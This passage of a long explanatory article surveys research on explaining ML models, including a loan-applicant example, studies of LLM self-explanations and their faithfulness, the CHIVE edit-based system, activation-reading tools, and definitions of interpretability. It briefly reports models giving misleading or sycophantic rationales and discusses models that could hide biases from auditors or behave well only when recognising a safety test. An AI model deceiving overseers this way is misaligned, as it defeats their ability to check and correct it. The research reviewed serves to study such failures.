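In the test, participants had to identify which features mattered, what the model would decide for new cases and which change would reverse a decision. The three groups did about equally well and were similarly satisfied. People who controlled the sliders found the task more mentally demanding than the fixed group did, and more frustrating than either of the other groups did.

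Control did change how people explored. Participants with sliders selected cases and generated explanations about twice as often as the fixed group. They also excluded features in a third of the instances where they could. Kölmel and colleagues think participants did this to make the task more manageable. People with random settings spent the longest on each case, perhaps because they were looking for a pattern in the settings. More activity did not lead to better understanding in either group.

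The fixed group rated its own understanding highest, reliably higher than the user-controlled group did, but it did no better on the test. Kölmel and colleagues relate this to the *illusion of explanatory depth*, people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand complex systems. People who moved the sliders may have noticed how much they still didn't know. In Cheng's study, by contrast, interactivity made people feel that they understood more. A company therefore can't tell from customers' confidence alone whether an interactive tool has helped them.

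The groups had equal information only in that all of them could generate as many explanations as they wanted. People with sliders generated more, and only changing the settings could force the program to leave a feature unchanged. Both differences should have favoured the people with sliders, yet they did no better. This is fairly good evidence that control over such settings has no large benefit of its own, at least for a task like this.

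The experiment is weaker evidence about lay people in general. All the participants were studying technical or engineering subjects, about half of them computer science. The researchers also excluded six people who failed questions about the instructions. Those who remained did well on the test in every group, which left little room for improvement. With about 21 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only a large difference.

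The unnamed features prevented people from relying on what they already believed, but they also removed a major reason to want control. The refused applicant knows that they can repay only 1 thousand and that a new job would reset their years of employment, but nobody knows anything comparable about feature B. An applicant who excludes income because they can't earn more is likely to find the remaining suggestions more useful, even if they learn nothing new about the formula.

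Most importantly, the experiment did not test what-if questions. Participants could only choose from ten prepared cases and request explanations of them. They could not enter a new value for A and see what the model decided, as Cheng's participants could with an applicant's exam scores. So the finding that sliders didn't help does not contradict Cheng's finding that editing inputs did. It is unclear how much of the benefit in Cheng's study came from choosing the inputs and how much from seeing more predictions.

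The results also don't apply directly to conversation, because the researchers in the Karlsruhe experiment didn't use the software's chat function. They suggest that a dialogue might be less demanding than sliders, since people could ask for clarification instead of learning to operate the controls. For people who use sliders, they recommend sensible default settings and short hints about what each adjustment can reveal.

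### Who benefits?

These experiments deliberately recruited similar people, so few of them can test whether lay people need simple explanations while experts can handle detail and control, as designers often assume. Bove excluded anyone who claimed to know much about AI, while Kölmel and colleagues accepted only technical students.

Cheng and colleagues looked for differences within their more varied group. People with a bachelor's degree answered about one more question correctly than people without one. Those who rated themselves as more technically literate reported better understanding but scored no higher. Neither education nor technical literacy reliably changed how much people gained from an interactive interface or from the chart. However, these estimates are imprecise. Graduates could have gained up to two fewer correct answers from interactivity than other people without the study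 detecting it.

*The Role of Individual User Differences in Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) examined personal traits more closely. Subject-matter experts and data scientists tried prototype software that builds models automatically, then rated their experience. Following Broniatowski, the study defined interpretability as making sense of a result and explainability as understanding how the system produced it. Users' ratings of interpretability and explainability formed separate but related groups, which fits his claim that the two are different experiences.

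Participants also took tests of numeracy and of *cognitive reflection*, the tendency to check an intuitive answer before accepting it. A typical reflection question is how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball together cost $1.10 and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5. People who did well on these tests found the software's results easier to make sense of. Neither self-rated expertise in data science nor being a subject-matter expert predicted this. None of the traits predicted how well people thought they understood how the system produced its results.

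This gives some reason to doubt that job titles are a good guide to what people will understand, but the evidence is weak. Only 43 of the 86 people recruited completed a test of the software, and only 38 of those also completed the questionnaire about their traits. The ratings measured how well people thought they understood the results, not how well they actually did, so people who are good with numbers might simply be more confident.

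Röber and colleagues found that men made larger errors than women when estimating house prices and relied on the model less often, even after the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI. They suggest that unmeasured factors such as confidence or anxiety about AI might be responsible. However, a difference in overall performance doesn't show that explanations help one gender more than the other.

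Lay people also have very different abilities. An accountant who was refused a loan may know nothing about machine learning but could easily use the lender's formula. A software developer might understand how the lender trained its model and still misread "debt: −4" in a list of attributions. The lender could test its letters by showing them to a varied group of applicants and asking which changes would get them the loan.

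## What happens when a language model answers questions about itself?

Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a language model that reads each application and writes "approve" or "refuse". The refused applicant can now ask the model all three kinds of question: how it judges applications, why it refused theirs, and what it would have decided if they had owed 3 thousand. It will answer each in the same fluent prose.

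Any of these answers may be false, because a language model generates an account of its own decision, called a *self-explanation*, the same way it generates other text, one token at a time. Nothing forces the account to match the process that led to the decision. TalkToModel, the earlier system for typed questions, answers a what-if question by running the model on altered data. But if the applicant asks the lender's language model "Would you have approved me with a debt of 3?", the model predicts what it would have decided without processing the altered application. The applicant can check a "yes" only by submitting that application in a new conversation.

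*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, argues that self-explanations are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection. One reason is that models can produce coherent but misleading rationales through bias, invention or sycophancy (telling users what they seem to want to hear). *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) reported tests in which the faithfulness of self-explanations depended heavily on the model and the dataset, so people could not generally trust them.

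### Inspecting a model or talking to it

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways of understanding a language model in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*. *Inspective* interpretability means examining the model's internals, as researchers do when they trace circuits. In *agentic* interpretability, the model builds a picture of what the user knows over a conversation of several turns and uses it to help the user understand the model better. The model also has to take the initiative, for example by clearing up a misunderstanding the user hasn't noticed, so a chatbot that only answers direct questions would not qualify.

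The term is easy to confuse with the subject of *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026). That paper uses "agentic" to describe the systems that need explaining, in which language models plan and carry out tasks with little supervision.

Kim and colleagues' examples are hypothetical. In one, a chess program has discovered strategies unknown to humans. It works out that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positions, and sets puzzles to match. In another, researchers question a model while they alter its internal activity, much as neurosurgeons talk to a patient during awake brain surgery. A deceptive model would then have to keep its answers consistent with what the researchers could see inside it.

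Kim and colleagues concede that conversation may be less complete in exchange for being interactive. It could miss important behaviour, especially if a model is trying to mislead the user, so they think inspective methods may suit high-stakes safety work better. An auditor who suspected the lender's language model of discriminating would have good reason to use them, since a model that hid a bias in its decisions could also hide it in conversation.

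Conversations are also hard to reproduce. Two auditors who question the same model will phrase their questions differently and may get different accounts. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this makes controlled comparisons exceptionally difficult, because the user's replies are part of the method. They suggest that the model write a summary at the end, which people could check and share, but the summary would be another self-explanation. *From Plausible to Actionable* adds that even identical inputs can produce different outputs and explanations from run to run. A single run is therefore weak evidence about whether a model's explanations are faithful.

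### Judging an explanation by the predictions it supports

Researchers cannot directly check a language model's explanation against the true reason for its answer. Many therefore test *counterfactual simulatability*, which is how well an explanation of one output lets an observer predict the model's outputs on altered inputs.

Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*. A user asks a model whether dolphins swim, and it answers "yes" because "all aquatic animals swim". The user would then expect a "yes" for starfish too. If the model answers "no", both of its answers are correct, since starfish crawl, but its explanation has misled the user about how it behaves.

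Chen, Zhong and colleagues were the first to apply this test to free-text explanations, in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023). They measured *precision*, the share of an observer's predictions that match the model's answers. Precision was about 80% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on yes/no questions, where guessing would give 50%. In one case, GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people there don't commonly eat pork, but it answered "no" when asked whether it was hard to find pork belly there.

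Precision did not correlate with how factually correct and logical people found the explanations. Chen and colleagues warn that training models to write explanations people approve of may therefore not make the explanations more useful for predicting the model's behaviour.

Limpijankit and colleagues extended the test to longer outputs, where an observer can predict what a text will include but not its exact wording. About 80% of the information that GPT-4 Turbo's explanations led people to expect appeared in its later news summaries, compared with only about 50% for medical suggestions. An explanation such as "include the key event" applies to almost any article, while medical advice can change completely with a small difference in symptoms.

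High precision alone doesn't show that an explanation helped, because the observer might have predicted the answers without it. Later studies therefore test observers in two phases:

1. The observer sees a question, the model's answer and an altered question, and predicts the model's answer to the altered question.
2. The observer makes the prediction again, this time with the model's explanation of its first answer.

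The researchers then run the model on the altered question to check the predictions. The explanation's contribution is the difference in accuracy between the two phases.

### Asking a model for the smallest change

A model can also explain its own answer by naming a change to the input that would have reversed it, which is called a counterfactual explanation. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven language models for such explanations. In one task, each model predicted from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. The other tasks were about house prices and heart disease. The researchers ran every model on every possible combination of inputs (1,920 in the income task), so they knew exactly where its answers changed.

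When the researchers simply asked for a counterfactual, the models' suggestions nearly always worked. In the income task, 97% of them reversed the answer in a new conversation. But they usually changed far more than necessary. When OpenAI's o3 had to alter a house to raise its own price prediction above $1.5 million, it chose the maximum size and number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors in 46% of cases. A lender's model that behaved this way might give a rejected applicant an accurate but unhelpful explanation, such as that it would have approved them with an income of 200 and no debt.

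The researchers then asked for the smallest change that would work, and the models changed too little. In the income task, the share of suggestions that reversed the answer fell to 36%. Across all three tasks, the models found the smallest change only 15% of the time. These mistakes could do more harm than the exaggerated suggestions. If the lender's language model made the same decisions as the old formula, but told the applicant that a debt of 4 thousand would have been enough, the applicant might repay 1 thousand and be refused again.

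Mayne and colleagues ruled out some simple causes. In a separate test, o3 always picked the nearest of four options, so measuring distance was not the obstacle for that model. Unstable answers were not the main problem either. When the team reworded the income task in 50 ways for Meta's Llama 3.3, 91% of the model's failed suggestions failed under every wording.

The written reasoning of another model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, offers a better clue. In 30 samples, it never explicitly tried to predict its own answer, and it often referred to the decision-maker as some other model. Instructing it to predict itself raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%. The researchers point out that standard training rewards models for knowledge of the world, but not for predicting what they would do in a separate conversation.

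### Evidence that self-explanations help

An explanation can be useful without identifying the exact point at which a decision changes. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested explanations from 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The models judged, for example, whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was about to leave. Each altered case differed from the original in at most two features, and for most tasks it came from a real dataset. Five language models, acting as observers, made predictions with and without the explanations.

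Explanations from every model improved the observers' accuracy, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. Observers who are often right already have little room to improve, so the researchers divided each gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an observer is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the normalised gain is 10/30, or 33%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so the best model's explanations corrected about a third of the observers' mistakes.

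The normalised gain varied widely by task. It was 43% for diabetes predictions but only 6% for moral dilemmas. For each of the ten models with published figures, 6–15% of cases were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers predicted wrongly after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved and so chose the men's deaths again, although its explanation had mentioned only the principle.

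If a model answers the same question differently on different runs, even a perfect explanation can't make it fully predictable. The researchers estimated that this randomness limits the normalised gain to 78% for one model and 91% for another. Their actual gains were about 35%, so randomness accounts for only a minority of the shortfall from 100%.

Mayne and colleagues define faithfulness by whether an explanation improves an observer's predictions. But an explanation could improve predictions by supplying background information about the task while misdescribing how the model reached its answer.

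### What people gained

Human observers may benefit much less from a model's explanations of its own answers than language models do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to altered yes/no questions. The volunteers' accuracy was 61.4% without explanations and 63.4% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance in a study of this size. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Volunteers sometimes predicted correctly at first, then switched to a wrong answer because of a persuasive but irrelevant detail in the explanation.

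When language models took the same kind of test, strong ones gained about 15 percentage points and weaker ones about 30. On questions that people also answered, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. Results from artificial observers are therefore a poor guide to what the lender's applicants would learn from an explanation, but most evidence on self-explanations comes from such observers.

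### Self-explanations compared with feature attributions

The same test can compare a model's own explanations with ones from separate methods. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), three fairly small language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and a fourth model predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. Some of the explanations were feature attributions, which a program produced by altering parts of the passage and measuring the effect on the answer. Hong and Roth put these into words, for example as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", followed by the evidence.

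| Explanation given to the observer | Gain in correct predictions, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning before its answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| The most influential sentence and word | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| The model's explanation after its answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Attributions reworded by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

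The attribution for a single sentence was more useful than the model's explanation after the fact, though the explanation read more naturally. Rewording the attributions to make them more fluent removed most of their value. Individual words hardly helped, probably because they lacked context.

Step-by-step reasoning gave the largest gain, but much of that gain came from information about the passage. When the observer used Llama 3's reasoning to predict the other two models' answers, it gained 18.2 points on average, compared with 24.0 when it predicted Llama 3's own answers. About three quarters of the gain therefore did not require reasoning from the model being predicted.

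### Finding causes by editing prompts

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, wanted to test explanations of the odd things models do in ordinary use, whose causes nobody knows in advance. They built a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), which works in four steps:

1. It runs a model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collects 30 responses to each.
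2. A second language model reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour.
3. An investigating agent edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. It typically runs 10–15 such experiments for each case.
4. A judge, also a language model, rates how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain a program containing a function that picks a random number. The function multiplies a random fraction by a value named "max", rounds down and adds a value named "min". When max is 10 and min is 2, the rounded number lies between 0 and 9, so the result lies between 2 and 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and it misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses.

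When the agent renamed the two values "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the error occurred in only 1 of 30 responses. With the names "upper" and "lower", it occurred 57% of the time. Removing the rest of the program made almost no difference, and adding a comment that explained what the two values did only reduced the error rate to 73%. Gemma was evidently relying on what the names suggested, although it often did the arithmetic correctly in the same response.

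An investigation like this costs about one to two dollars. Karvonen and colleagues rely only on the measured effects of the edits, because many of the agent's written explanations probably miss something.

These measurements were used to build a test. Each item pairs an edit with the claim that it would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. The false claims are hard to spot because they involve edits that the investigating agent had selected as worth trying.

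### Three tools for reading activations

Karvonen and colleagues first used this test to find out whether tools that read a model's activations help to predict the effect of an edit. The predictor was another language model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. It saw the conversation and the claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also consult one of three tools up to five times:

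- An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions in ordinary language about another model's activations.
- A *natural-language autoencoder* describes the activation at a given token in words.
- A *sparse autoencoder* breaks an activation down into internal features, each with a short label.

The researchers scored each predictor by how often it rated a randomly chosen true claim as more likely than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect predictor would score 1. The table gives the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma and includes two other predictors.

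| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved any predictor's score, and two made Gemini's considerably worse. The tools also showed no benefit for a second target model, or when the researchers allowed more tool calls and had an AI agent spend a night looking for better ways to use the tools.

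Such tools had done well in earlier tests, in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden quirk and asked an auditor to find it. Karvonen and colleagues think the quirks were easier to find because they appeared in the activations as concepts absent from the prompt. The cause of a natural mistake is usually something in the prompt, such as the name "max", which the predictor can already see.

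Supporters also value these tools for suggesting causes to test. Karvonen and colleagues examined this benefit using four published cases in which natural-language autoencoders had pointed to the cause of a model's behaviour. They gave two older Claude models only a description of each behaviour. In every case, both models included the published cause among their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. Four cases are too few to show that the tools never suggest anything new, but these discoveries didn't depend on looking inside the model.

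### Seeing a concept without knowing its effect

The natural-language autoencoder's outputs may explain why the tools didn't help. Karvonen and colleagues examined 479 claims about edits that did change Gemma's behaviour. Only three of these claims (0.6%) had at least one description, among those the predictor requested, that explicitly stated that the edited factor caused the behaviour. Of all the requested descriptions, only 0.02% stated this. The descriptions almost always mentioned both the factor and the behaviour without connecting them.

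Weaker hints were more common. Another judge found at least one such hint in 47% of these cases, but also in 30% of cases where the edit had no effect. These hints added almost nothing to what the predictor could learn from the conversation.

In one example, a user asked for a script for the tabloid headline "Gilligans Island Star Gave The Crew More Than Expected", and Gemma wrote a story about the actor's secret charity work. When "Crew" was replaced with "Fans", Gemma no longer wrote about charity. The descriptions of Gemma's activations mentioned charity at various points, but at the word "Crew" they mentioned only a 1960s television show. The predictor wrongly concluded that the word didn't matter and lowered its estimated probability from 34% to 20% that replacing it would stop the charity story.

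The tool did help in some cases. In one, Gemma had wrongly explained a code fragment as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation, and the predictor had to estimate how likely Gemma was to do so without the surrounding program. The tool's descriptions kept repeating that phrase and never mentioned the surrounding program. The predictor correctly inferred that Gemma had memorised the association, and raised its estimate from 25% to 72%.

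Knowing which concepts a model represents doesn't tell us how they affect its answer, just as a list of the lender's features doesn't tell us their weights. A tool might show that the lender's language model was representing the applicant's debt just before it wrote "refuse". The applicant still wouldn't know whether a debt of 3 would have changed the decision, or whether debt had any influence. Circuit research tries to trace how concepts affect the answer, and the most persuasive evidence in the Dallas study was that replacing the Texas features changed the answer.

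The list is enough for some purposes. Someone monitoring a model may only need to know that it represents the idea of being tested, even if they can't tell what it would have done otherwise.

Karvonen and colleagues offer more than one explanation for the missing connections. Activations may not contain enough information about causes, in which case researchers would also need the model's weights or circuits. Or the information may be there, and better tools could find it.

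### Training models to predict themselves

Researchers can train models to predict their own behaviour if ordinary training doesn't teach them to. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded a model when its written reasoning let an observer predict its answers to altered questions. Some alterations added or removed a planted cue, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. The training raised the observer's score by 35 points on these questions, but by only 2 points on more varied ones.

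Karvonen and colleagues used CHIVE's experiments as training data. They showed a model one of its own conversations and asked whether a particular edit would have changed its behaviour. They took the correct answer, yes or no, from the experiment's measured result. They trained two of Alibaba's Qwen models, with 8 billion and 397 billion parameters. Both improved substantially on new cases and performed about as well as Opus 4.8 did as an outside observer.

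The improvement carried over to planted cues, which were not part of the training. In one test, users described a personal conflict and added their own opinion of who was in the wrong. The researchers asked the model whether its verdict would change without that opinion. Before training, the smaller model answered "yes" every time. Afterwards it answered "yes" in 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% of those where it hadn't. The larger model improved less. At first it never answered "yes", and after training it did so in only 11% of the cases where the opinion had mattered.

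Training the models to explain their behaviour in their own words was less successful. Before training, their explanations didn't help any of five observers predict the effects of edits. After training, the explanations helped weaker observers but misled stronger ones, because the models confidently described specific effects that were often wrong. These results differ from those of Mayne and colleagues (2026), perhaps because their models explained simple judgements about tidy records, while CHIVE collects unusual behaviour and mistakes.

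### Whether a model knows itself better than others do

A model that predicts itself well may have learned its habits from examples, as an outsider could, or it may have *privileged access* to information about its internal state. Karvonen and colleagues tested this with the smaller Qwen model and a Llama model of similar size. They trained both models on the same 23,944 examples of Qwen's behaviour, then did the same with examples of Llama's behaviour. Privileged access should have given each model an advantage in predicting itself, but the other model did just as well in both cases.

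Mayne and colleagues had reported the opposite. A model's own explanations gave observers a normalised gain 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher than explanations by other models that had given the same answer. Their test compared explanations by large models without special training, while Karvonen and colleagues compared yes/no predictions by small models after training. Karvonen and colleagues note that another team found privileged access with the same pair of small models, using planted cues, and suggest that the effect may be fragile or may need more training data when the behaviour is more varied.

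Even if the advantage is real, it is small. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, other models' explanations provided roughly nine tenths of the benefit. So the lender's applicant would lose little if a different language model wrote the explanation from the same application and decision.

### When someone can simply run the edit

The most important limit of the CHIVE test is that the tools could only read activations. Karvonen and colleagues excluded methods that intervene inside a model because a predictor that could change the prompt would be running the experiment it was supposed to predict, and changing the activations would come close to that. Their negative result therefore applies to three tools that read activations, not to circuits or interventions. The highest score a predictor could reach is also unknown, because some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edit.

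The main tests also used models that answered without reasoning first, and behaviour with a fairly clear cause. The tools still gave no benefit when the researchers included less clear cases, or when they let one of the models reason before answering. That model's reasoning could be misleading. When asked to choose two shows from a list, it picked *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and its reasoning attributed the choice to the show's popularity. When the agent moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.

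Anyone who can run a model can get such answers directly, and Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that predicting them has no practical use in itself. If the applicant asks about a debt of 3, the lender can submit the altered application 30 times and report how often the language model approves it. This test would be more reliable than asking the model what it would have done.

The researchers intend the test as a stand-in for questions that no simple edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well only because it recognised that it was in a safety test, without mentioning this in its output. Developers already use activation-reading tools to investigate such questions, but cannot independently check the results. The tools' failure on questions with known answers is a reason to be cautious about those results.

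## Do the three notions reduce to one?

Counterfactual simulatability judges an explanation by whether it helps someone answer what-if questions. If explaining a model only meant helping people answer such questions, and knowing how it works only meant being able to answer them, one notion could replace all three. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several reductions of this kind.

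### Explanation as answers to what-if questions

In a 2003 book, the philosopher James Woodward defined an explanation as something that answers questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Buijsman (2022), in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*, applies his definition to AI. An explanation needs a generalisation about how changes in some quantity X affect an outcome Y, and a statement of the value X actually had. It must also meet three conditions:

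1. The explanation and the description of the outcome are at least approximately true.
2. According to the generalisation, the actual value of X leads to the actual outcome.
3. For at least one other value of X, the generalisation correctly gives a different outcome.

For the refused loan applicant, the generalisation is the lender's formula, and the actual values are the figures in the application. A debt of 3 meets the third condition because the formula correctly gives an approval for that debt.

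In Buijsman's version, X is a program's input and Y is its output, so the explanation is about the program, not the world. In the world, a flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow, not the reverse. But if a program calculates the height from the shadow, the shadow's length explains the program's output.

Woodward's definition makes what-if questions central to explanation, but Buijsman argues that a single what-if answer is not enough. Suppose a baseball breaks a window. "It wouldn't have broken if the ball had been slower" helps because it suggests a rule, that glass breaks above a certain speed. "It wouldn't have broken if the Earth had been much heavier" is also true, since stronger gravity would have pulled the ball down before it reached the window, but it explains very little to someone who doesn't see that connection.

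An applicant whose letter says that an income of 34 would have been enough must similarly infer that more income generally helps. With a neural network, the inferred rule may be wrong. Buijsman mentions an image classifier that labelled a dragonfly on a yellow shovel as a banana, but classified the same picture correctly when the shovel was red or blue.

By this standard, many popular methods don't produce explanations. Saliency maps and feature rankings show which inputs matter, but include no rule for what happens when those inputs change. Even LORE, which gives both a rule and counterfactuals, falls slightly short. In one example, its rule covers the refusal of a clerk under 26 with an income of 800 and no car, and in a separate counterfactual an income above 900 would have led to approval, but neither covers an income of 850. Buijsman still thinks such tools are valuable for finding faults.

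Some experimental evidence supports requiring a rule. In van der Waa and colleagues' study of the insulin app, rules helped people identify which factors mattered, but didn't help them predict the app's advice, perhaps because each rule covered only one decision. Two examples for each decision helped with neither task.

Woodward's account can also cover questions about how a model works, because X can be an internal part of the model as well as an input. Researchers answered one such what-if question by replacing the Texas features inside Claude 3.5 Haiku with California features, after which the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". This makes the reduction more plausible, since an account of a mechanism can be tested the same way as an account of a decision.

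### A table with a million answers

Suppose the lender describes each applicant by 20 yes-or-no features and approves anyone who has at least 12 of them. It keeps this rule secret but publishes a table of every possible application and its outcome. The table has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 rows, of which 263,950 are approvals. Reading the whole table at one row a second, without a break, would take about 12 days.

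The table gives the answer to every what-if question about the inputs, yet it seems to explain nothing. An applicant with 11 of the 20 features could look up nine rows and find that any one of the missing features would have been enough for approval. They could do the same for all their friends and still not realise that the lender just counts features.

Buijsman considers this objection and accepts that a generalisation can be a list pairing every input with its output. The table therefore meets Woodward's minimal conditions but lacks *depth*. Hitchcock and Woodward, in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, contrast deep explanations, such as Newton's account of the tides, with shallow ones, such as "the salt dissolved because it was placed in water". As Buijsman describes their view, a deeper explanation answers more what-if questions. But the table already answers all such questions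 about this lender, so the number it answers can't alone be what is wrong with it.

Buijsman replies, in part, that a good explanation uses abstract quantities. If a pigeon trained to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet card, "because the card was red" is a better explanation than "because it was scarlet". But too much abstraction makes an explanation worse. "Because it saw something red, or got food, or felt a tickle on the chin" covers more cases, but most of it is irrelevant to this peck.

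He also prefers explanations that apply to more than one model. For example, an image classifier learned to recognise a tench, a fish that anglers prize, by the fingers holding it. It made this mistake because an irrelevant feature usually accompanied the right answer in the training data. The same explanation applies to many mistakes by other programs, whereas a table describes only one program.

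The second reply doesn't solve the problem here, because the rule "approve anyone with at least 12 features" is also about a single lender, yet it is far better than the table. Abstraction works better, because the number of features an applicant has is more abstract than 20 separate answers and reduces the table to 21 rows, one for each number from 0 to 20.

This suggests that understanding requires compression. The full table contains all the information in the short version but is too long for anyone to take in. Compression isn't enough, though, since a computer could compress the table into a small file that nobody can read. The short version has to use ideas the person already has. A short version may not exist. If the lender had tossed a coin to fill in each row, almost certainly no rule much shorter than the table would reproduce it.

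What-if questions are a good way to check whether an explanation is correct, but a person can know the answers to all of them and still not understand the model.

### Interpretability as ease of computation

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares types of model by how hard it is for a computer to answer fixed questions about them. It counts a type of model as more interpretable when those questions are easier to answer.

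Suppose a lender checks three conditions: an income of at least 30 (A), at least 5 years in the job (B) and a debt of at most 4 (C). It approves anyone who meets at least two. An applicant who meets only A is refused.

- *Minimum change required* is the smallest number of features that would have to change to reverse the decision. For this applicant it is one, since gaining either B or C would be enough.
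- A *minimum sufficient reason* is the smallest set of the applicant's features that guarantees the decision, whatever the other features are. Here it is "no B and no C", because A alone can't lead to approval. "No B" isn't sufficient, since someone without B could still qualify with A and C.
- *Counting completions* means fixing some features and counting how many ways of filling in the others lead to approval. If B is absent, there are four combinations of A and C, and only one of them, with both present, leads to approval.

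These questions are simple to answer for three features, but Barceló and colleagues study how the difficulty grows with the size of the model. They count a question as easy if a computer can always answer it in *polynomial time*, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. *NP-complete* problems have no known polynomial-time solution, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Most also believe that *Σ₂ᵖ-complete* problems are harder still, and that *#P-complete* problems, which are counting problems, have no exact polynomial-time solution.

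| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Counting completions | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A decision diagram is like a decision tree, except that its branches can rejoin. These results apply to diagrams that test each feature at most once on any path. A *perceptron* is a weighted sum with a threshold, like the lender's original formula. Finding the minimum change for a perceptron is easy because the weights show which features to change first. Counting completions is harder because many combinations of weights can reach the threshold.

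The results partly confirm the common belief that simple models are more interpretable than neural networks. Decision diagrams do better than multilayer networks on all three questions, and perceptrons do better on the first two. On the third, a computer can at least approximate the count quickly for a perceptron, but not for a multilayer network unless standard assumptions about complexity are wrong. Decision diagrams and perceptrons each do better than the other on one question, so neither is more interpretable overall.

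Barceló and colleagues also showed that finding the minimum change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, provided that the weights have limited precision and a further unproven assumption about complexity holds.

Later research applies complexity theory to other cases. *Hard to Explain* (2024) studies explanations that account for which inputs are realistic, and *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) studies ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) covers additive models, and *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) covers reasons that make a linear model's decision likely rather than certain.

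The main objection is that what is easy for a computer may not be easy for a person. A computer can find the minimum change for a 500-feature perceptron almost instantly, but nobody can keep 500 weights in mind. The million-row table is an even clearer counterexample. Complexity theory measures time relative to the size of the model, and the table is so large that a computer can answer all three questions in polynomial time by searching its rows. By this measure, complete tables would be at least as interpretable as perceptrons and decision diagrams on every question, and more interpretable on some.

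Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that most definitions of interpretability involve people, that their results depend on the choice of questions, and that they consider only the worst cases. They don't claim to have found the right definition. Their results are more useful for deciding what a lender can promise. A lender with a large neural network should not guarantee every applicant the smallest change that would reverse a refusal, because its software may not be able to find that change in a reasonable time.

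### Defining interpretability through symmetries

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, include the user in their definition. A symmetry, in their sense, is a transformation that preserves some structure. They propose that a model is interpretable to a particular user if it satisfies four symmetries:

- The user can predict the model's outputs. Translating an input into the user's own terms and predicting from there gives the same result as running the model and translating its output.
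- The model can work from a compressed version of the input that keeps everything relevant to the task.
- The model's concepts mean the same to the user as they do in the model.
- The model has a form that the user can reason about, such as a weighted sum.

Barbiero and colleagues regard the first condition as essential but "not enough". One of their reasons resembles the objection about the table. Checking a user's predictions for every black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels would require a table with 2¹⁰⁰ (about 1.3 × 10³⁰) rows. That is far too many to check, though the paper is wrong to say it exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe.

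The second condition deals with this by requiring compression, and the last two exclude a compressed file that nobody can read. Suppose a model outputs "yes" when exactly one of two features is present. A student who can only think in weighted sums can't reproduce this, because a weighted sum that gives "no" when neither feature is present and "yes" for each feature alone must also give "yes" for both together. A researcher who knows more kinds of formula can reproduce it, so the model is interpretable to the researcher but not to the student.

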